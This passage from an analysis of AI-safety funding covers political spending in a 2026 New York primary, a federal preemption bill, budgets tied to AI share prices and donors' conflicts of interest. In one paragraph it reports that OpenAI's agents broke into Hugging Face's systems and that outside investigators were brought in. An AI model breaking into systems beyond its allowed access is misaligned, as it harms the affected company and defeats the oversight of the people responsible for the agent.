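Leicht's main example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a group of political funds that supports AI safety, wanted to elect Alex Bores, and a rival group called Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the presumptive nominee from the start. The money raised Bores's profile but also turned the race into a national story about technology companies buying elections. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have begun advising members to take no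 position on AI.

One race can't show whether the money helped or hurt Bores, because the favourite won. Leicht's explanation of the backlash is still plausible. Opponents can attack a small group of wealthy donors for much less than the donors spend. Each side also has a reason to enter any race the other has joined, so doubling the budget may mostly raise the price of television advertising.

Leicht thinks narrow funding also limits which laws are possible. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have applied the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI across the country and strengthened the federal centre for AI standards. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leading safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. They expected a better offer later, and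 their allies included unions and child-safety campaigners who would never have accepted the trade. Leicht admits he liked the draft. He worries most that other politicians with unusual ideas about safety will now keep quiet.

Leicht proposes funding many separate organisations that can talk to different parts of both parties, even if they sometimes fight each other. Opponents would have no single target, but legislators might hear contradictory requests from people who all claim to speak for AI safety. Supporters of a single strong coalition argue that a divided movement wins nothing. Leicht's plan looks better while nobody knows which policy would work, but a single coalition looks better once there is a good bill that needs every available vote.

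Leicht thinks political groups also need time to test their messages, hire respected senior people and build a record in Washington before they can spend large sums well. He advises future donors to announce now what they would support, so that organisations can start before the donors sell their shares. An early promise could help a founder recruit colleagues, but a funder with cash would have to pay their salaries until the promised money arrives.

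### Budgets that follow AI shares

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge can change quickly, because each $1 change in the share price moves it by about $1.35 billion. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17, so the pledge lost roughly $19 billion on paper. That is ten times what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Five days later the shares fell below the $83 offer price, according to headlines collected on finanzen.at's *Circle Your Calendars* (2026).

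They could fall much further. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, but it reported a net loss of $80 billion and has committed to spending some $900 billion on computing. Will Hobbs, an investment manager quoted by Krudy, found the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the sale went well while investors were souring on AI shares in general.

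Suppose that in a few years AI safety receives $5 billion a year, of which $3 billion comes from people with AI shares and $2 billion from older technology fortunes. Each donor gives a fixed proportion of their wealth. If AI shares then lose 60 per cent of their value and other technology shares lose 25 per cent, giving falls by

0.6 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.3

billion dollars a year, or 46 per cent. The older fortunes offer some protection, but not much, because they fall at the same time. Organisations that had hired for a $5 billion field would have to cut staff, as AI Safety Camp did after FTX collapsed. A crash would also leave AI companies with less money for computing, which might slow them down and give safety researchers more time. Researchers who had lost their jobs would be unable to use it.

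When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and one other outside group to investigate. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is close to one year's share of the two-year sum that the funder's staff recommended. OpenAI could call on experienced outsiders at short notice because a donor had already paid to build the team.

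Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. This is only partly true of Redwood's grant, because Coefficient Giving's main donors invested in Anthropic but made their fortune at Facebook. It would be much truer of a similar grant from an Anthropic founder or the OpenAI Foundation.

Such donors would have a conflict of interest even if they never interfered. Suppose someone holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $10 million to a group that investigates it. If the group's findings lower the share price by 1 per cent, the donor loses $100 million. A donor who has pledged 80 per cent of the shares to charity could tell themselves that $80 million of the loss would fall on good causes. A 1 per cent fall would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $1.7 billion, based on its 2025 figures, which is more than it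 planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving.

Inside Philanthropy reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, which worries groups that monitor AI. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board. He is better placed than most directors to recognise useful safety work, but the foundation still has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

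Donors can reduce both dangers by selling some of their shares early and reinvesting the proceeds elsewhere. They can also pay several years of a grant in advance, so that neither a crash nor an unwelcome finding can end it halfway through. Selling early means giving up any later rise in the share price, which will be hard for people who expect AI to become far more valuable. Most Anthropic employees will not be able to sell until spring.
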